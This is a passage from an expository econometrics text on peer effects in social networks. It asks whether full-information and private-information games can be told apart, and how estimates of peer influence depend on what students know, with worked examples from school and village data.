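The construction fails if some κ_i is zero. This happens, for example, when a student has no shock of her own and only follows her friends. Under full information, her effort rises and falls with theirs, but in the private-information game she sees only her own shock, which never varies, so her effort doesn't vary either. We could repair the construction by giving her a private signal about her friends' shocks, but she would then know more than her own shock, which makes it a different game. Miyashita shows that single signals of this general sort are enough to reproduce any information structure in a broad class of games with quadratic payoffs and normal signals.

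Normality is a convenience. For other distributions, we can define student i's private shock as

t_i = r_i − β Σ_j a_ij E[r_j | r_i].

The same proof works as long as different residuals always lead to different private shocks, because the student can then still infer r_i from t_i.

Both imitations leave β, the network, and the effects of characteristics unchanged, and alter only the shocks and what students know about them. If the analyst's model lets shocks be correlated in any way, it contains both structures, and the two are observationally equivalent in Koopmans's sense. Assuming independent shocks could reveal that one structure had replaced the other, as it could with the false demand and supply lines of Koopmans's prankster.

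An analyst who observes only the covariances of people's actions, and not their characteristics, can't even tell whether people influence each other. Bergemann and colleagues show that any covariance matrix of actions has at least three explanations. In their three-person example, the second and third people's actions each have a variance of 3.75, and their covariance is 2.75.

At least three explanations can produce the same correlation between two people's actions. The first is that they have similar incentives and ignore each other. The second is that their incentives are independent but they have full information, and each raises their action by about 0.4 for every unit of the other's. The third is that their incentives are independent and neither influences the other, but neither can observe their own incentive exactly. Each receives a signal that mixes their own incentive with other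 people's, so they make similar mistakes. An analyst studying a classroom usually has more evidence, because the way average effort varies with classmates' characteristics can reveal β, the strength of peer influence.

### More than one network

The imitation also depends on the network, since κ_i contains the weights. Miyashita points out that two information structures that produce the same behaviour under one set of payoffs may produce different behaviour when the payoffs change, for example after a new tax. Similarly, two accounts that fit one classroom equally well may not both fit a classroom with a different network.

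Suppose a school randomly assigns students either to pairs or to classes of 25 in which each student gives all classmates equal weight. The students play the full-information game with β = 0.5 and independent shocks of variance 1. The residuals then have a correlation of 0.8 within pairs and 0.11 within classes. For the private-information game to fit the same data, the shocks themselves would need to have these correlations. But random assignment gives no obvious reason why partners' shocks would be so much more alike than classmates' shocks.

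The same problem arises when a full-information model is used to reproduce private-information data. If the private shocks are independent with variance 1, the shocks in the full-information model must have a variance of 1.25 and a correlation of −0.8 in pairs, but a variance of 1.01 and a correlation of −0.03 in the classes.

The analyst can usually tell the games apart if she sees several networks and assumes that the joint distribution of two students' shocks is the same in all of them. Random assignment makes this assumption plausible for shocks that students bring with them, such as a liking for algebra. It is less plausible for shocks that arise after assignment, because partners who sit together face the same distractions.

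### Large classes

In a large class with equal weights, each student has little effect on any other, and if the shocks are independent, these small effects partly cancel out.

As before, write c for a classmate's response to an extra hour of somebody else's incentive, which is about 0.041 hours in a class of 25 with β = 0.5. With the same shocks, a student's efforts in the two games differ by

c(βe_i + Σ_{j≠i} e_j).

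If shocks have a standard deviation of one hour, this difference has a standard deviation of c√(n − 1 + β²), or about 12 minutes in a class of 25 and 6 minutes in a class of 100. It shrinks towards zero as the class grows, because c is roughly proportional to 1/n. An analyst who looks at one student per class would find it very hard to distinguish the games.

The class average behaves differently. With equal weights, every column of M sums to 1/(1−β), so under full information each shock raises the class total by 1/(1−β) times its own size. If ē is the average shock, the average residual is ē in the private-information game and ē/(1−β) in the full-information game. The variance of the class average, for shocks with variance σ², is therefore

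σ²/n under private information and σ²/[n(1−β)²] under full information.

The variance of a class's average effort is 1/(1−β)² times as large in the full-information game as in the private-information game, regardless of class size. When β = 0.5, the ratio is 4. In a class of 25 with σ = 1, the standard deviation of average effort is then 0.4 hours with full information and 0.2 hours with private information.

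These facts are compatible because a class of 25 contains 300 pairs of students. Under full information, each student's residual has a variance of 1.08, barely above 1, and the residuals of any two students have a covariance of only 0.12. But the variance of the class's average residual is (1.08 + 24 × 0.12)/25 = 0.16, and most of it comes from the covariances.

With normal shocks and 50 classes, an estimated variance has a sampling error of about 20 percent, so a factor of 4 would be easy to detect. Stronger peer effects make the factor much larger. Lewbel and colleagues estimate a β of 0.85 for small classes, and at that value the factor in an equal-weights class would be about 44.

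Both formulas appear in the literature. In the 2015 article by Blume and colleagues, shocks are private, and independent shocks enter the variance of a group's average without a multiplier. *Identifying Social Interactions Through Conditional Variance Restrictions* (Graham, 2008), by contrast, uses variances to estimate the social multiplier. *Identification of Social Interactions*, by Blume, Brock and colleagues, presents a simplified version of Graham's model in which students respond to the realised average of their class, so independent shocks are multiplied. An analyst who attributes extra variance in class averages to peer effects therefore assumes that students can react to one another's shocks. If the shocks were independent and private, the multiplier would be 1 however strong the peer effect was.

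### Shocks that all the students see

Some things are hidden from the analyst but not from the students. Everyone in a class soon knows whether the teacher is good, even if the data contain no measure of it. Write w for the list of such shocks, one for each student. The students treat w in the same way as the public part m, so efforts are

M(m + w + e) under full information and M(m + w) + e under private information,

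where e again stands for the remaining, independent shocks. The contribution of w is Mw in both games. If a good teacher raises everybody's incentive by an hour and β = 0.5, everybody studies two hours more, whether or not they know about one another's bad weeks. In *Identification of Social Interactions*, Blume and colleagues have an equation of the private-information kind, in which the unobserved group effect is multiplied by 1/(1−β) and the individual shock is not.

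Shocks shared by a whole class can hide the difference between the games, because they make classmates' residuals move together even if all other shocks are private. In the class of 25, under full information, with independent shocks of variance 1 and no teacher effect, residuals have a variance of 1.081 and a covariance of 0.122. Suppose instead that individual shocks are private with variance 0.960, and that the teacher adds the same amount, with variance 0.0304, to every student's incentive. The teacher effect contributes 4 × 0.0304 = 0.122 to every variance and covariance, so the residuals again have a variance of 1.081 (0.960 + 0.122, allowing for rounding) and a covariance of 0.122. If all the shocks are normally distributed, the analyst can't distinguish the two cases.

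The teacher effect in this example has a standard deviation of only about ten minutes of study a week, so it would take very good data on teachers to rule it out. The full-information game can't always reproduce data from the private-information game, however. If class averages vary no more than independent shocks would make them vary, the full-information game predicts too much variation because it multiplies the shocks, and adding a teacher effect would only make the fit worse.

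An analyst can use differences in class size to tell the two games apart. For the private-information game to produce the same data as the full-information game in a class of 15, the teacher effect would need a variance of 0.051 rather than 0.030. If teachers are assigned to small and large classes at random, their quality should vary equally in both, so the same teacher effect can't explain the data from both. Project STAR assigned students and teachers at random to classes of different sizes, and Blume and colleagues mention it as a setting where strong assumptions about variances are relatively appealing.

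They also warn that random assignment doesn't by itself make students' shocks independent. It makes the students interchangeable, but the shocks of every pair of classmates can still have the same positive correlation. A flu outbreak in one classroom would have that effect. The comparison of class sizes could also mislead the analyst if noise or disruption varies more among small classes than among large ones.

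### What the analyst assumes, and what she can tell

In every row of the table, we assume that β is positive and known, best responses are linear, and the students have a common prior and all know the network. Unless otherwise noted, they also know all the characteristics the analyst uses.

| What the analyst uses and assumes | Can she tell the games apart? |
|---|---|
| Average effort given characteristics and the network | No. It is Mm in both games. |
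| Average effort, using a characteristic that classmates don't know | Yes. It affects classmates' effort only under full information. |
| The whole distribution of effort, with independent shocks | Yes. Connected students' residuals are correlated only under full information. |
| The whole distribution in one network, with any correlation between shocks allowed | No, except in special cases such as κ_i = 0. |
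| Several networks, with the same joint distribution of shocks in each | Usually. |
| One student from each large equal-weights class, with independent shocks | Hardly. The difference vanishes as classes grow. |
| Averages of equal-weights classes, with independent shocks of known variance | Yes. Their variances differ by the factor 1/(1−β)². |
| Equal-weights classes of one size, with independent individual shocks and a class-wide shock that only the students see | Not always. A small class-wide shock can make private information look like full information. |
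| The same, with several class sizes and shocks whose variances don't depend on size | Yes. |

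## Can peer effects be estimated without knowing which game was played?

Often they can. Average effort is Mm in both games, so a method that recovers β from averages works in both if the averages contain enough information. Methods that also use the variation around the averages can give very different answers in the two games.

### The reflection problem

The best-known case in which averages contain too little information is the reflection problem, which Manski described in 1993. Suppose that students respond to the average effort ȳ and the average characteristic x̄ of a large class:

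y_i = α + γx_i + δx̄ + βȳ + e_i,

where α is a constant. To find ȳ, average both sides over the class. The shocks average out, which leaves ȳ = α + (γ+δ)x̄ + βȳ, and so

ȳ = [α + (γ+δ)x̄]/(1−β).

Average effort is an exact linear function of the average characteristic, so the researcher never sees one change without the other. Substituting for ȳ in the first equation gives

y_i = α/(1−β) + γx_i + [(δ+βγ)/(1−β)]x̄ + e_i.

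A regression of effort on x_i and x̄ produces three numbers, but there are four unknowns. With γ = 1, the coefficient on x̄ is 1 both when β = 0.5 and δ = 0 and when β = 0 and δ = 1. The regression therefore can't distinguish students who copy half of any change in their classmates' effort from students who ignore that effort but benefit from their classmates' family income.

Knowing which game was played would not help. Krauth (2025) notes in *Peers as treatments* that students in Manski's model respond to the behaviour they expect from their peers, while most later empirical work assumes they respond to their peers' actual behaviour. If they respond to actual behaviour in a class of ordinary size, the last equation gains a term βē/(1−β), where ē is the average shock. This term has mean zero given the characteristics, so the three coefficients stay the same.

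Differences in class size can help. A student is not her own classmate, so in a class of n students, one with a high x has classmates with a slightly lower average x. If two classmates differ by one unit in x, their average efforts differ by

[γ(n−1) − δ]/(n−1+β).

With γ = 1, β = 0.5 and δ = 0, this gap is 0.89 hours in a class of 5 and 0.98 in a class of 25. With β = 0 and δ = 1, it is 0.75 and 0.96. Blume and colleagues report that two group sizes are enough to recover the parameters. The formula holds in both games because it concerns averages. But in classes of normal size, the differences are so small that the estimates are likely to be imprecise.

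### Friends of friends

A network offers a better solution, because different students have different peers. In the line of three students with β = 0.5, suppose that student 3 wins a scholarship that raises her incentive by an hour. The average efforts of students 1, 2 and 3 rise by 1/6, 1/3 and 7/6 of an hour, respectively. Student 2 is student 1's only friend, so dividing student 1's increase by student 2's gives β = (1/6)/(1/3) = 0.5.

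The calculation works even if the scholarship has a contextual effect on student 2, perhaps because student 3 now owns better books. Student 2's effort would then rise by a different amount, but student 1's would still rise by half as much as student 2's, because the scholarship affects student 1 only through student 2's effort.

In a larger network, the researcher uses the characteristics of friends' friends, A²x, as an instrument for the average effort of friends, Ay. An instrument is a variable that helps to predict Ay but has no direct effect on the student's own effort and is unrelated to her shock. The usual method, two-stage least squares, first predicts Ay from x, Ax and A²x. It then regresses effort on that prediction together with x and Ax. To see why A²x helps with the prediction, write out the average effort of peers:

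E[Ay] = γAx + (βγ+δ)A²x + β(βγ+δ)A³x + …

The best-response equation contains x and Ax, but not A²x. The method therefore works if βγ+δ is not zero and A²x is not a combination of x and Ax. Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin (2009) showed in *Identification of peer effects through social networks* that the second condition generally holds, although it fails for some network structures. Formally, it requires I, A and A² to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the other two.

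In a class with equal weights, every friend of a friend is either another friend or the student herself, and

A² = [1/(n−1)]I + [(n−2)/(n−1)]A.

When the condition fails, the reflection problem returns. The condition holds in the line of three because A² has a positive entry for students 1 and 3, where I and A have zeros. Advani and Malde (2018) point out in *Methods to identify linear network models* that identification depends heavily on such zeros. If everyone in a classroom actually interacts with everyone else, student 3 may influence student 1 directly, which would make the instrument invalid.

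Researchers often add a separate constant for each school, called a fixed effect, to absorb shared influences such as a good headteacher. With fixed effects, Zenou explains, the sufficient condition becomes that I, A, A² and A³ are linearly independent. The line of three fails this test because A³ = A, but a line of four passes because its end students are three links apart.

Like any method based on averages, this one requires the students to know the characteristics the researcher uses. If shocks are private and only students 2 and 3 know about the scholarship, student 2 studies 2/7 of an hour more and student 1 does not change her effort, so the ratio is zero instead of 0.5. A researcher who isn't sure which game the students play should therefore prefer characteristics like age or sex, which people two links away are likely to know, over ones like a mother's schooling.

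### How often does a known network suffice?

Blume and colleagues argue that the reflection problem has received too much attention. They prove that a researcher who knows both A and C, the weights matrix for contextual effects, can almost always recover γ, δ and the taste for conformity from individual data. The exceptions have measure zero among all possible pairs of networks. If both kinds of influence operate through the same connected network, recovery fails only when the weights are equal.

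They also offer a simple check. For each student i, the researcher adds up a_ik c_ki over all other students k. This sum is the total weight of the round trips from i to a peer and back. If two students have different totals, the researcher can recover the parameters. With C = A, the total in the line is 0.5 for student 1 and 1 for student 2. In a class with equal weights, it is 1/(n−1) for everyone. The researcher can also recover the parameters if parents' contributions benefit a whole school while effort spreads only within classrooms.

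The condition almost always holds, but it fails when all weights are equal, which researchers without friendship data commonly assume. A network with nearly equal weights satisfies the condition but provides weak instruments, so the estimates may be too imprecise to be useful.

A pair of Dartmouth roommates, for example, is an equal-weights class of two, so averages alone can't separate the effect of a roommate's grades from the effect of her ability. Replacing the roommate's grades with their expected value, as in Blume and colleagues' reading of the regression, doesn't solve this problem.

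### Two regressions for Ana and Ben

A pair in which one can rule out contextual effects shows what the instrument achieves. Ana and Ben are each other's only peers, with β = 0.5. Each has a public characteristic x that adds one hour to their own incentive per unit and does not directly affect the other. All characteristics and shocks are independent, with variance 1. Ben's equilibrium effort is then

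(2/3)x_A + (4/3)x_B + (2/3)e_A + (4/3)e_B under full information, and

(2/3)x_A + (4/3)x_B + e_B under private information.

Suppose a researcher with data on many such pairs uses ordinary least squares to regress Ana's effort on Ben's effort and Ana's characteristic, x_A. Because the regression controls for x_A, only the other terms in Ben's effort affect the estimated coefficient on his effort.

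Under full information, those terms have a variance of 16/9 + 4/9 + 16/9 = 4, and their covariance with Ana's shock is 2/3. The estimate tends to

0.5 + (2/3)/4 ≈ 0.67.

The regression suffers from simultaneity bias because when Ana has a good week, Ben studies more in response, and the regression attributes part of her good week to his influence.

Under private information, Ana's shock does not reach Ben, so there is no simultaneity bias. But Ana responds to the effort she expects from Ben, and his actual effort also contains his shock. Once x_A is held fixed, Ben's effort has a variance of 16/9 + 1 = 25/9, and Ana can foresee only the part that comes from x_B, with variance 16/9. The estimate tends to

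0.5 × 16/25 = 0.32.

The bias here comes from noisy measurement. *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions* (2026) describes the same problem in a discrete choice model, where the average behaviour researchers observe equals the average people expected plus an error.

Suppose the researcher now uses x_B as an instrument for Ben's effort. One more unit of x_B raises Ben's average effort by 4/3 hours and Ana's by 2/3, so the estimate tends to 0.5 in both games. Two-stage least squares replaces Ben's effort with the prediction (2/3)x_A + (4/3)x_B, which is the effort Ana expects from him in the private-information game. The prediction also leaves out e_A, the source of the simultaneity bias under full information.

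If the shocks had a variance of 4 instead of 1, ordinary least squares would give 0.75 under full information and 0.15 under private information, while the instrumental estimate would still be 0.5. If the shocks are independent, a least-squares estimate above the instrumental one points to full information, and one below it points to private information. This test can fail when the shocks are correlated, because a private-information game with a shock variance of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.8 also gives a least-squares estimate of 0.67.

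The instrument is valid only if x_B does not affect Ana directly. If x_B had a contextual effect of 0.2, the instrumental estimate would tend to 0.7/1.1, or about 0.64. The error would be the same in both games.

### Methods that use more than averages

Instrumental-variable estimates are often imprecise, so researchers have also looked for information in variances and covariances. One approach is maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. It requires the researcher to specify how the shocks enter the efforts, which differs between the two games.

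Suppose she assumes full information and independent normal shocks, and estimates the peer effect from the pairs by maximum likelihood. If Ana and Ben have full information, her estimate tends to 0.5. If they have private information, the way their average efforts vary with x_A and x_B still suggests 0.5, but their residuals are uncorrelated, which in a full-information model suggests zero. Her estimate then tends to 0.22, between these two values.

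Assuming private information when the students had full information does less harm. In the private-information game with independent shocks of equal variance, the maximum-likelihood estimates are the parameters that best fit the average efforts. The estimate of β therefore still tends to 0.5, though the usual standard errors are wrong. A researcher who assumes full information but allows any correlation between the shocks also gets 0.5 in both games, because the residuals then contain no information about β.

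| Method, applied to many pairs with β = 0.5 | Students had full information | Students had private information |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, controlling for own characteristic | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Least squares, controlling for both characteristics | 0.80 | 0 |
| Friend's characteristic as instrument | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Likelihood assuming full information and independent shocks | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood assuming private information and independent shocks | 0.50 | 0.50 |
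| Either likelihood, allowing any correlation between shocks | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The same distinction applies to Lung-fei Lee's 2007 method for comparing classes of different sizes, which uses each student's deviation from her class average. Lee's instrumental version relies on how these deviations vary with characteristics, so it works in both games. His likelihood version also uses the variance of the deviations. Under full information, a shock changes a student's deviation by a factor of (n−1)/(n−1+β), because her classmates' responses narrow the gap between her and them. When β = 0.5, the factor is 0.67 in a pair and 0.98 in a class of 25. If shocks are private, the factor is 1 in every class, and the likelihood version underestimates β.

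Bryan Graham's 2008 method relies entirely on variances. *Efficient Peer Effects Estimators with Group Effects* (2021) restates its model, in which a class's average outcome equals a class effect, such as teacher quality, plus the average shock times a multiplier. The method compares how much class averages vary in small and large classes. If teachers are assigned at random, their contribution to the variance is the same in both and cancels out.

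For example, suppose shocks have variance 1, classes have 15 or 25 students, and students respond to the whole class's average with β = 0.5. Under full information the multiplier is 2, so shocks add 4/15 to the variance of the average in small classes and 4/25 in large ones, a difference of 0.107. The researcher can estimate the shocks' variance of 1 from differences between students within a class, so she knows that without peer effects the difference between class sizes would be 1/15 − 1/25, or 0.027. The ratio of 0.107 to 0.027 is 4, its square root is the multiplier of 2, and she correctly infers that β = 0.5. Under private information, the difference between class sizes is 0.027 even though β is 0.5, so the same calculation leads her to infer that β = 0.

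The method also works when all classes are the same size, if some kinds of class have more varied students than others.

Blume and colleagues also propose a method based on variances for researchers who see only group averages, and theirs assumes private information. It relies on observed characteristics spreading through the network while private shocks do not. To cancel the shocks, they multiply the variance of each group's average by the group's size and compare groups with different networks. Their theorem requires at least five groups of three or more people, known networks in which influence is not evenly balanced, and independent characteristics and shocks.

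A simplified version compares pairs with lines of three, again with γ = 1, δ = 0, β = 0.5 and unit variances. Under private information, group size times the variance of the average is 4 + 1 = 5 for pairs and 4.22 + 1 = 5.22 for lines, where the 1 comes from the shocks. The difference of 0.22 depends only on β. Under full information, the shocks also spread between group members, raising the values to 8 and 8.44. A researcher who assumed private information would attribute the whole difference of 0.44 to characteristics and conclude that β is 0.60.

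### Project STAR without friendship data

Lewbel and colleagues estimated peer effects in Project STAR without knowing who was friends with whom. They first regressed each student's math score on the characteristics of everyone in the class. The unknown friendships affect the coefficients for every characteristic in the same way, so comparing the coefficients for two characteristics can remove that effect.

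Suppose β = 0.5 and two characteristics each have an effect of 1 on a student's own score. Only the second has a contextual effect, which is 0.5. If one student's first characteristic rises by two units and her second falls by one, her own incentive rises by 2 − 1 = 1. Her friends gain from her extra effort but lose the same amount through the contextual effect, so their scores don't change. In any network, this is the only combination of changes that raises her average score by one point and leaves everyone else's unchanged, and researchers can find it from the regression coefficients.

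Researchers can't recover β from the combination alone, because they don't know the own and contextual effects separately. They need further restrictions, such as a characteristic with no contextual effect or coefficients that are the same in small and large classes.

Their estimates of β, 0.85 in small classes and 0.92 in large ones, are statistically significant and imply very strong peer effects. If something raised every student's own incentive by one point, average scores would rise by 1/(1−0.85), or 6.7 points, in small classes and by 12.5 points in large ones. These multipliers are sensitive to small errors in β. If β were 0.80 instead of 0.85, the small-class multiplier would fall to 5. Lewbel and colleagues nevertheless find that encouraging students to make more friends would have small effects, which could be negative depending on class size.

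The method's main assumption about friendships is that they are unrelated to the shocks and to students' characteristics. This is doubtful for a characteristic like sex, since young children often choose friends of their own sex. Lewbel and colleagues show how to relax the assumption by making it conditional on other characteristics, but they call even the weaker version strong.

### Effort and grades

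Most data sets record grades rather than effort. *Identifying Peer Effects in Networks with Unobserved Effort and Isolated Students* (Houndetoungan, Kouame and Vlassopoulos, 2026) examines what difference this makes. In its model, a student's grade is the sum of her effort, a school effect such as teaching quality, and a personal shock. Better teaching raises grades without changing effort, so the gain does not spread from friend to friend.

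Let q be the school effect on grades. A student's effort depends on her friends' average effort, which is their average grade minus q and their average personal shock. When we rewrite the best response in terms of grades, the constant contains q − βq for a student with friends but q for a student without friends, who has no βq to subtract. The usual regression gives both kinds of student the same constant, which biases the estimate of β. In simulations with a true β of 0.7 and only 5 percent of students without friends, the usual regression gave estimates of 0.42 to 0.45 when the school effect was not zero.

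The researchers then used Add Health data on the grades of 68,430 students in 141 schools, 22 percent of whom named no friends. All three regressions use the characteristics of friends' friends as instruments.

| Constants in the regression | Estimate of β | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One per school | 0.507 | 0.028 |
| One per school, plus a common adjustment for students without friends | 0.751 | 0.041 |
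| Two per school, for students with and without friends | 0.856 | 0.044 |

A test of whether the instruments are consistent with one another rejects the first two regressions but not the third. The choice of regression also matters for policy. Under the third set of estimates, better teaching that raises grades by 0.1 points does so for every student. But if a campaign that makes students value grades more raises the grades of students without friends by 0.1 points, it raises those of the best-connected students by 0.7.

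Houndetoungan and colleagues assume full information. Their estimates of the shocks depend on this assumption, but their estimate of β does not, as long as students know the characteristics used as instruments. They separate shocks to effort, which spread to friends, from shocks to grades, which do not, and estimate a variance of 0.05 for effort shocks and 0.29 for grade shocks. In a private-information game with independent shocks, effort shocks would not spread either, and the method would count them as grade shocks. The low estimated variance of effort shocks could therefore mean that effort varies little for unobserved reasons, or that friends don't know about most of those reasons.

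### Friendships are not random

All these methods have trouble because people choose their friends. Zenou gives the example of farmers deciding whether to adopt a risky new technology. If farmers who like risk are also more sociable, well-connected farmers will adopt it more often even if nobody influences anybody.

Instruments don't automatically solve this problem. Suppose ambitious students from poor families seek out friends in richer circles. Among students from poor families, those whose friends' friends are rich will then be unusually ambitious, so the instrument will be correlated with their own shocks. This error, like other errors in the averages, is the same in both games.

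School fixed effects remove differences between schools, but not the sorting of students within them. One way to address this sorting is to model how friendships form. In an earlier version of the study of effort and grades, Houndetoungan, Kouame and Vlassopoulos (2024) give intelligence as an example of an unobserved trait that may affect both friendships and grades. They estimate such traits from the pattern of friendships, then control for them in the regression for grades. The 2026 version reports that the main findings hold under this correction. Its success depends on whether the friendship model captures the traits that affect both friendships and grades.

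Researchers can use chance events instead of such a model. Zenou describes a study of Swedish criminal networks by Lindquist and colleagues, which covers 108,018 people. It uses 679 deaths of co-offenders to see how losing one person affects those one, two and three links away. In a school, a lottery for tutoring could serve the same purpose. If Ben wins a place, his effort rises for a reason unrelated to why he and Ana became friends.

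Even with a lottery, the share of a student's friends who win is not entirely random. Suppose struggling students have a 70 percent chance of a tutoring place and others have 40 percent. A student with struggling friends will then tend to have more tutored friends, and she may differ from other students in other ways. As Zenou explains, Borusyak and Hull solve this by subtracting each friend's chance of winning from the lottery result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) before averaging. A friend who had a 70 percent chance then counts as 0.3 if he wins and −0.7 if he loses.

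The lottery still leaves two problems. If Ben passes on what his tutor taught him, the tutoring affects Ana directly as well as through his effort, and the estimate mixes the two. And if shocks are private and Ana doesn't know that Ben has a tutor, she won't respond, so the researcher will estimate a β of zero. It would help to ask the students whether they know who won.

### What does the coefficient mean?

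Kline and Tamer (2011) argue in *Some Interpretation of the Linear-in-Means Model of Social Interactions* that many researchers misinterpret even a correct estimate of β. For example, they quote a study of drug use that describes its estimate as the effect of moving a teenager from a school where no classmates use drugs to one where half do. But in the model, the newcomer also influences those classmates, so their behaviour does not stay fixed.

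If two peers' shocks are normal and independent, regressing one person's outcome on the other's, with both people's characteristics held constant, gives a slope of 2β/(1+β²), which is 0.8 when β = 0.5. The slope equals the peer effect, β, only if the shocks have a correlation of exactly −β. Both results assume that people respond to one another's actual outcomes. In the private-information game with independent shocks, the slope would be zero.

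The coefficients on characteristics are also easy to misread. In the pair, a characteristic with a coefficient of 1 raises a student's own effort by 4/3 of an hour because of feedback. For a characteristic shared by everyone in a group, the full effect is the coefficient divided by 1−β. Kline and Tamer recommend reporting the full effects, much as researchers report changes in probability instead of raw coefficients for models of yes-or-no choices. If the characteristics are public, these effects are the same in both games.

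Kline and Tamer treat the regression as the outcome of a full-information game, which lets them read β as a best response. In the private-information game, β can similarly be read as a student's response to a one-hour rise in the effort she expects from her peers. An estimate of 0.5 from averages is therefore compatible with a student who studies half an hour more whenever her friend studies an hour more, and with one who does so only when she could have predicted her friend's extra hour.

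Krauth avoids the question by not estimating β. If a school assigns students to classes at random, a regression of scores on classmates' average characteristics can measure the effect of replacing a randomly chosen classmate of one type with a randomly chosen classmate of another. For example, the estimated effect of replacing a boy with a girl includes any change in how motivated or disruptive the class is. It also includes all of the students' responses to one another, whatever they know, but it can't separate the influence of classmates' effort from that of their characteristics.

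## Does the equivalence survive unknown friendships or non-linear choices?

The equivalence can fail in both cases, because average behaviour can then depend on what students know about one another. The two games imply the same average effort when effort is a linear function of the shocks, since unexpectedly good and bad weeks cancel out. But effort is not a linear function of the links between students, because each link multiplies the effort of the person at its other end. Linearity also fails when students make a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to join a club, instead of choosing how many hours to study.

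### Links multiply effort

Suppose Ana and Ben each have an own incentive of one hour and face no shocks. Ana has a 50 percent chance of responding to Ben's effort, with β = 0.5. Otherwise she ignores him, and her row of the weights matrix sums to 0 instead of 1. Ben has the same chance of responding to Ana, independently of whether she responds to him.

If each knows only their own link, Ana can't tell whether Ben responds to her. She expects him to study z hours on average, so she studies 1 + 0.5z hours if she has a link and 1 hour if she does not. Ben is in the same position, so

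z = ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 + 0.5z),

which gives z = 4/3. With a link, Ana therefore studies 1 + 0.5 × 4/3 = 1.67 hours.

| Who responds to whom | Ana's hours if both know the network | Ana's hours if each knows only their own link |
|---|---|---|
| Neither responds | 1 | 1 |
| Only Ben responds | 1 | 1 |
| Only Ana responds | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| Both respond | 2 | 1.67 |
| Average | 1.375 | 1.333 |

The averages differ because Ben's effort depends on Ana's link if he knows about it. If both know the network, Ben studies 1.5 hours on average when Ana responds to him and 1.25 when she does not, because her extra effort raises his if he also responds to her. His effort therefore tends to be higher when it affects hers. If he can't see her link, he studies 1.33 hours on average in either case.

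*Seeing the forest for the trees?* gives the general formulas. For a particular network A, the efforts are

(I − βA)⁻¹m if everyone knows the network, and

m + βA(I − βE[A])⁻¹m if each person knows only their own links.

In the second formula, (I − βE[A])⁻¹m is the list of efforts that people expect from one another, and each person applies her actual links to that list. Averaged over all possible networks, the two formulas become

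m + βE[A]m + β²E[A²]m + β³E[A³]m + … and

m + βE[A]m + β²(E[A])²m + β³(E[A])³m + …

The two series differ in how they count chains that use the same link twice. The chain from Ana to Ben, back to Ana and on to Ben again has three steps but needs only two links, so it exists with probability 1/4. The second series multiplies 1/2 once for each step, which gives 1/8. In general, the average of a squared weight is at least as large as the square of the average weight, so average effort is higher when people know the network. The proof requires all the weights to vary independently.

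If every student responds to the average effort of her friends, the weights on those friends can't vary independently, because one friend can count for more only if another counts for less. If such students all have the same incentive, they study the same hours in every network, whatever they know about it. Even with unequal incentives, the gap between the full-information and private-information versions can be tiny. Suppose each of three students has one friend, picked at random from the other two, and β = 0.5. An extra hour of incentive for one student raises her own effort by an average of 1.202 hours if everyone knows who picked whom, and by 1.200 hours if students know only their own pick. Uncertainty about links seems to matter more when friends' total influence varies from student to student, either because students respond to the sum of their friends' efforts or because some have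 no friends.

The effect on estimates of β can be much larger than the gap in averages suggests. Among pairs in which Ana responds to Ben, we can compare those in which Ben also responds to Ana with those in which he does not. If both know the network, Ben's effort differs by 1 hour between the two groups and Ana's by 0.5, so the ratio of her difference to his is 0.5, the true β. If they know only their own links, Ben's effort differs by 0.67 hours but Ana's is the same in both groups, so the ratio is zero. Methods that rely on friends' friends use similar comparisons, and they work only if people know something about their friends' friendships.

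### What villagers know about each other's links

*Seeing the forest for the trees?* reports a 2015 survey of how much people know about their networks. It covered 4,554 villagers in 75 villages in Karnataka, India, where a 2012 survey had recorded 12 kinds of relationship between households. Each respondent was asked whether five pairs of other people socialised, lent each other money or exchanged advice, and could answer "don't know".

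Respondents did not guess 46 percent of the time. When they guessed, they were right only 37 percent of the time, worse than tossing a coin. Answering "no link" every time would have been correct for about two-thirds of the questions. Respondents often reported links that did not exist, and the researchers calculate that the guesses imply a network at least 38 percent denser than the real one.

Much of this ignorance came from not knowing of the people in a pair, rather than not knowing whether they were linked. Respondents knew of both people only 64 percent of the time, and when they did, they answered "don't know" in 16 percent of cases. With each additional step in the network between a respondent and a pair, "don't know" became 11 to 15 percentage points more likely, and respondents became 11 points less likely to identify an existing link correctly.

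These villages average 196 households, so students in a class of 25 probably know more about each other's friendships than the villagers do. But many studies of peer effects use friendship networks that span whole schools, and a student in a school of a thousand may know as little as the villagers.

The survey also casts doubt on whether people's beliefs about links are right on average. Suppose Ana and Ben both overestimate the probability of the other's link by 38 percent, putting it at 0.69 instead of 0.5, and each knows the other does this. Each then expects the other to study z = 1 + 0.69 × 0.5z hours, or about 1.53. Each studies 1.76 hours with a link and 1 hour without one, so average effort is 1.38 hours. The mistake raises average effort slightly more than not knowing each other's links lowers it.

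### Guessing the network from one's own friends

So far, people could learn nothing about others' links from their own. But a student who quickly makes many friends at a new school may infer that other students there have many friends too. Chaudhuri, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Games Under Network Uncertainty*, analyse a game in which people make such inferences. Everyone knows how likely each possible network is, sees at least their own friends, and updates their beliefs about the rest by Bayes' rule. They respond to the sum of their friends' efforts, and there is exactly one equilibrium if the strength of influence is below 1/(n−1).

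In their opening example, the society is either dense or sparse, but nobody knows which. People with many friends infer that it is probably dense. They expect their friends to have many friends too, and therefore to work hard, so they work harder themselves. People with few friends infer the opposite.

An example with four people illustrates the size of this effect. Each person has an incentive of 1, and the influence per friend is 0.2. Each friendship forms with probability 0.8 in a dense society and 0.2 in a sparse one, and the two are equally likely.

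| Number of friends | Effort if people infer the density from their own friends | Effort if everyone knows that each friendship has probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.77 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.22 | 2.00 |

The difference between having one friend and having three rises from 0.67 to 0.90. An analyst who ignored the inference would need an influence of about 0.24 per friend, instead of the true 0.2, to explain the larger difference.

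On a particular network, uncertainty can also raise everyone's effort above the full-information level. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove this for networks with a core, whose members are friends with everyone, and a periphery, whose members are friends only with the core. If people know they are in such a network, those in the periphery can work out all of it from their own friendships, but core members can't, because they are friends with everyone whatever the size of the core. The result holds if all such networks are equally likely, there are at least seven people, and the core contains at most half of them.

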